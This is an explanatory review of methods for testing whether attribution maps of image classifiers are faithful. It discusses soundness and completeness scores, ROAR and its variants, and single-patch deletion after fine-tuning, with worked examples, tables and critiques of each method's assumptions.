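Researchers ranking attribution methods for an existing network have no known correct attributions to compare against, so in practice they remove pixels and measure how the output changes. The resulting images differ from the network's training data, and every way of dealing with this has a drawback.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists three choices that affect the results of such tests: how many pixels to remove at once, what to replace them with, and whether to track the network's confidence in the class it predicted or in the true class.

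### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues keep the original network and fill in the removed pixels from neighbouring ones, as in ROAD. They limit each claim to one model and one dataset because the results varied so much in their experiments.

They propose two scores, one for each way in which a map can be wrong. It can highlight pixels that the network doesn't use, or miss pixels that it does use. Let $A$ be the set of pixels with positive attribution, $I$ the set of pixels that the network uses, and $u_i$ the amount of information about the label that it gets from pixel $i$. The scores are

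$$\mathrm{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap I} \phi_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \phi_i}, \qquad \mathrm{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap I} u_i}{\sum_{i \in I} u_i}$$

Soundness, like Attr%, is the share of attribution that falls within a region, in this case the pixels that the network uses. Completeness is a kind of recall, the share of the network's information that comes from pixels with attribution. It is unrelated to the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. Suppose a network gets 5, 3 and 2 units of information from three pixels. If a map gives an attribution of 6 to the most informative pixel, 2 to a pixel that the network ignores and 0 to the rest, its soundness is 6/8 = 75% and its completeness is 5/10 = 50%.

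Nobody can calculate these scores directly for a real network, because $I$ and $u_i$ are unknown. Li and colleagues therefore assume that if the network is less accurate with one set of pixels than with another, it gets less information from that set:

$$\mathrm{acc}(F_1) < \mathrm{acc}(F_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in I \cap F_1} u_i < \sum_{i \in I \cap F_2} u_i$$

The procedure for soundness reveals each picture bit by bit:

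1. Show only the 2% of pixels with the highest attribution, and fill in the rest.
2. Reveal the next 1% in every picture and measure the network's accuracy again.
3. If accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, mark the new pixels as false attribution.
4. Repeat until the network reaches a chosen accuracy. Soundness is the share of the revealed attribution that has no such mark.

For example, suppose three steps reveal attributions of 5, 3 and 2, and accuracy after each step is 20%, 20.5% and 40%. Only the 3 counts as false, so soundness at 40% accuracy is 7/10.

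The procedure for completeness removes pixels instead:

1. Choose a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, on maps with values from 0 to 1.
2. Remove every pixel with an attribution above the threshold, and fill the gaps.
3. Record how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means a more complete map.

This puts maps in order of completeness, but doesn't give the percentage in the definition.

Li and colleagues used both scores to compare six methods on a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, with five photographs from each of the 1,000 classes. No method led on both scores, so even for one network and one dataset, the best method depends on which kind of error matters more. GradCAM and IBA were among the soundest. IBA searches for a mask over a hidden layer that lets through only the information the network needs. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a smooth mask over the regions that affect the output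 most, did well on completeness but was less sound. Li and colleagues recommend complete methods for clinical medicine, where doctors need to see every relevant feature, and sound methods where a false alarm would do more harm.

### What accuracy can reveal about information

The assumption about accuracy is a strong one because it implies that accuracy never falls as more of the picture becomes visible. Information can't be negative in these definitions, so a set of pixels always contains at least as much of it as any smaller set inside it. But a real network's accuracy can fall. For example, revealing a boat in a photograph labelled "dolphin" may change the network's answer from right to wrong.

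The soundness procedure also requires that two sets of pixels with equal accuracy contain equal information, which the assumption doesn't cover. If a network can recognise a dolphin from either its fin or its head, and a map ranks the fin first, the head adds nothing to accuracy once the fin is visible. The procedure then marks the head as false attribution even though the network uses it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a pixel's contribution can depend on which others are visible. To limit the problem, they reveal pixels in batches and stop before accuracy levels off. But they judge each batch once for the whole dataset, so pixels that helped in one picture can count as false because they didn't help in most others.

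Completeness depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order, which Li and colleagues see as an advantage over ROAD. They altered attribution maps in ways that barely changed the order of the pixels, for example by adding 0.6 to every value. ROAD produced almost the same curve for some of these maps, and the smallest distance between its curves averaged 0.014. The smallest distance between completeness curves averaged 0.503.

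This shows that completeness is sensitive to the scale of a map, but not that it should be. Squaring the attributions 1, 0.5 and 0.2 gives 1, 0.25 and 0.04. A threshold of 0.4 removes two pixels with the original map but only one with the squared map, so squaring can lower completeness even though both maps rank the pixels identically. Grainy maps with a few very high values may score low for the same reason. On the VGG-16, maps from Integrated Gradients and three smoothed versions of it lowered accuracy by less than 20 percentage points at every threshold, possibly because few of their pixels exceeded the threshold.

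### Checking the scores on synthetic data

Although their paper criticises synthetic benchmarks, Li and colleagues tested both scores on synthetic data. They generated 1,000 examples of 200 random numbers each, and labelled an example positive if its numbers added up to more than zero. Their linear model also adds up the numbers, so it is always right, and the correct attributions follow from the values. They then added attribution to the correct maps or removed some, 1,000 times each. Adding attribution should lower soundness and raise completeness, while removing it should lower completeness and leave soundness unchanged.

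They conclude that both scores behaved as expected. One sentence in their results gives the changes in completeness the other way round, probably by mistake.

The test is consistent with their criticism, because they object to applying rankings of attribution methods from edited images to ordinary photographs, whereas here they used synthetic data to test a score. A score that failed on a model this simple would deserve little trust on a harder one. But their own argument about simplified tasks limits what a pass can show. The numbers contribute separately to the total, while the pixels of a photograph interact, and the synthetic examples have no neighbouring pixels from which to fill a gap.

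A watermark dataset would make a better test. With random labels, researchers would know which region a network that relies on the watermark uses, so they could check whether soundness agrees with Attr%. This check would be useful even if methods ranked differently on photographs.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to deal with unfamiliar pictures is to train a new network on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the fall therefore came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

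Their test, ROAR, removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and then retrains in the same way. The lower the accuracy after retraining, the better the method. They ran the test on three photograph collections, removing 10 to 90% of the pixels and training five new networks for each combination of method and percentage removed.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random order of pixels, and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of 15 noisy maps, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps, did far better. Both have to be built on a basic method, and the best one was the plain gradient on ImageNet and Food-101 but Guided Backpropagation on a collection of bird photographs.

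Because ROAR involves retraining, it tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the missing pixels probably mattered to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may carry the same information.

Removing pixels can also create a new clue, as in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 counterexample. Both sets of photographs had lost their middle, and one set also had a class-dependent gap. Retrained networks reached an accuracy of 0.66 on the set without the gap (a bar chart in the paper gives 0.60) and 0.88 on the set with it. A network trained on the original photographs scored 0.24 and 0.29, so without retraining the two kinds of damage looked about equally severe. No ordinary attribution method would mark the classes this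 neatly, but Rong and colleagues' tests showed that masks from real attribution maps also reveal information about the class.

GradCAM also leads on natural images under ROAR. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70% were gone, while GradCAM found pixels that clearly mattered. However, smoothing the maps of another method, InputIBA, raised its score to about GradCAM's level. The slight blur that Song and colleagues applied also improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, though it had no clear effect on GradCAM. Since ROAR and ROAD both give smooth maps better scores, their agreement on GradCAM's lead is weak evidence that it is more faithful.

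### Pixels that count against the class

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes ROAR's poor results to the fact that a network may not use every pixel that could help it predict the label. A faithful map covers only the pixels that the original network relied on. When those are removed, a new network can learn from other predictive pixels, so accuracy may stay high even if the map is perfect.

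Cai and colleagues particularly blame pixels with negative attribution, a problem they call the sign issue. ROAR leaves these pixels in place because it removes the highest values first. Suppose a vertical stroke appears in 80 pictures of a 1 and 20 pictures of a 7, so a picture with the stroke has a 20% chance of being a 7. In the 1s, the stroke has positive attribution and ROAR erases it. In the 7s, the stroke suggests the wrong digit, so it gets negative attribution and stays. Only 7s now contain the stroke, so the new network can learn that any picture with it is a 7.

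A pixel that raises a class's logit can get negative attribution if the attribution is computed for the class's probability instead. For example, if the logits for "cat" and "dog" are equal and a pixel adds 1 to "cat" and 2 to "dog", the probability of "cat" falls from 50% to 27%.

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels, removing the others and retraining. In this test, high accuracy counts in favor of the attribution method. Removing and keeping the top-ranked pixels correspond to what Sarpong and Commey call comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively. The table shows the accuracy of networks retrained with a tenth of each picture left, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two photograph collections.

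| Dataset | Pixels left | Random order | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest 10% (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | Highest 10% (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest 10% (lower is better) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest 10% (higher is better) | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
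| STL-10 | Lowest 10% (lower is better) | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| STL-10 | Highest 10% (higher is better) | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

Integrated Gradients ranks first of the three methods on all three datasets in the test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels, although on CIFAR-10 its lead over SmoothGrad is smaller than the variation between training runs. On MNIST, it ranks last in the other test, even though the images and original network are the same.

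Cai and colleagues regard this as a sign that keeping pixels is the better test, because they expected Integrated Gradients to win on theoretical grounds. That is a weak argument, because the test is supposed to find out which method is best. They also replaced missing pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients used, which may have helped that method. Keeping pixels also doesn't prevent leaks. A map that highlighted a different corner for each class would score very well, because a new network could tell the class from the position of the surviving pixels.

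The sign issue also explains only part of the 2018 results. Squaring the attributions moves strongly negative pixels to the top of the ranking, so ROAR removes them too. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, the basic methods became slightly better than a random order but remained far behind SmoothGrad-Squared.

To save time and stay closer to the original network, Cai and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training the existing network a little further. Their fastest version adjusts only the last layer, on 10% of the data, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the earlier layers don't change, it should be harder for the network to learn a new clue from the shape of the gaps.

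They used this version on ImageNet with two networks, keeping the top 10% of pixels. On a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad, 24.7% to 18.1%. Changing only the network, to a Swin Transformer, reversed the ranking on the same photographs. SmoothGrad got 27.3% and Integrated Gradients 9.9%, barely more than the 8.0% for a random order.

One of their two explanations for this collapse is that contributions can cancel. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the two variables are equal all along the straight path from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1, 1)$. The gradients along it are therefore zero, and so are both attributions, although changing either variable alone would change the output. Averaging over several paths helped on the Swin Transformer, but it may not help in this example, since the Shapley values are also zero.

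### Fine-tuning for one missing patch

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune the network only once and use it to score every attribution method. They divide each picture into 16 square patches and, during fine-tuning, remove one patch at random from half of the ImageNet training pictures. The network therefore gets used to missing patches, but their positions carry no information about the class.

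To score a method, they delete each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. They also add up the map's attributions within each patch. If $a_n$ is the list of 16 patch attributions for picture $n$ and $\Delta_n$ the list of 16 falls in the logit, the in-domain single-deletion score is the average rank correlation over all $N$ pictures:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho(a_n, \Delta_n)$$

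A perfect order gives 1, and a random map gives about 0.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so Hesse and colleagues measured how much. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original ResNet-50 and the fine-tuned one, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The GradCAM maps differed by 0.047 and 0.193 in the same two comparisons. Accuracy on intact photographs rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%.

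These checks are reassuring, but another architecture is a lenient baseline, and 0.049 is still more than a third of 0.133. Comparing two ResNet-50s trained from different random weights would show whether fine-tuning changes the network less than full retraining does.

The ranking was stable. Across five fine-tuning runs with different seeds, the rank correlations were at least 0.996. With 4 patches instead of 16, the correlation was 0.93, and with 64 it was 0.90.

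Among methods that work on any standard network, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of random pixel values scored best, at only about 0.25. Deleting one patch at a time misses redundant evidence, as removing one bird part does in FunnyBirds, so a faithful map that credits two interchangeable patches loses points. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that all the maps are poor.

BagNet, which has no such interactions because it scores small patches separately and averages the results, did much better, reaching 0.80 with its own built-in maps. Deleting a patch from its input changes the output by roughly that patch's own contribution, so the test suits it unusually well.

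The test also can't detect whether a map finds the right pixels within a patch, which is 56 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide. But adding up the attributions in each patch lets random positive and negative values cancel, as blurring did for Rao and colleagues. It also makes every map equally coarse, so the comparison between GradCAM and Integrated Gradients is fairer than under ROAD.

### From photographs to cartoon birds

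Hesse and colleagues compared their score with three others. Two use ImageNet and the original ResNet-50. One of these removes more and more of each picture in order of attribution, and the other deletes single patches without fine-tuning. The third comes from FunnyBirds, the rendered birds with removable parts. The scores are on different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

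| Method | ImageNet, gradual removal, original network | ImageNet, one patch, original network | ImageNet, one patch, fine-tuned network | FunnyBirds, one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |

For Integrated Gradients, the random baseline did better on photographs, and the zero baseline, which Hesse and colleagues describe as black, did better on the synthetic birds. They take this as a sign that the best baseline depends on the dataset. It may, but the networks and tests also differed. The bird network learned from rendered scenes, and the FunnyBirds test removes a beak or a wing by rendering the bird again, while the ImageNet test blanks out a square. The gap between the two baselines on FunnyBirds is also small,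 and that dataset has only 500 test images.

The same results include a reversal like the one Li and colleagues found. With a zero baseline, which Li and colleagues also report using for their ImageNet maps, Integrated Gradients beats GradCAM on the synthetic birds but loses to it on photographs. With the random baseline, it beats GradCAM on both. A reversal between synthetic and natural images can therefore depend on a single setting of one method. The margins are narrow and the metrics differ from ROAD, so this doesn't explain the CIFAR-100 result.

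Fine-tuning alone changed which method led on the photographs. GradCAM was ahead of both versions of Integrated Gradients on the original network, but slightly behind the random-baseline version after fine-tuning. Either unfamiliar gaps had favoured GradCAM, or fine-tuning changed what the network used.

Hesse and colleagues published all four scores for 19 methods, many of them variants of one another. The FunnyBirds ranking correlates at about 0.67 with the ranking from the fine-tuned ImageNet network. The two rankings from the original ImageNet network, which use the same photographs and weights, correlate at about 0.64. In this comparison, changing the score on the same photographs altered the ranking about as much as switching from photographs to cartoon birds.
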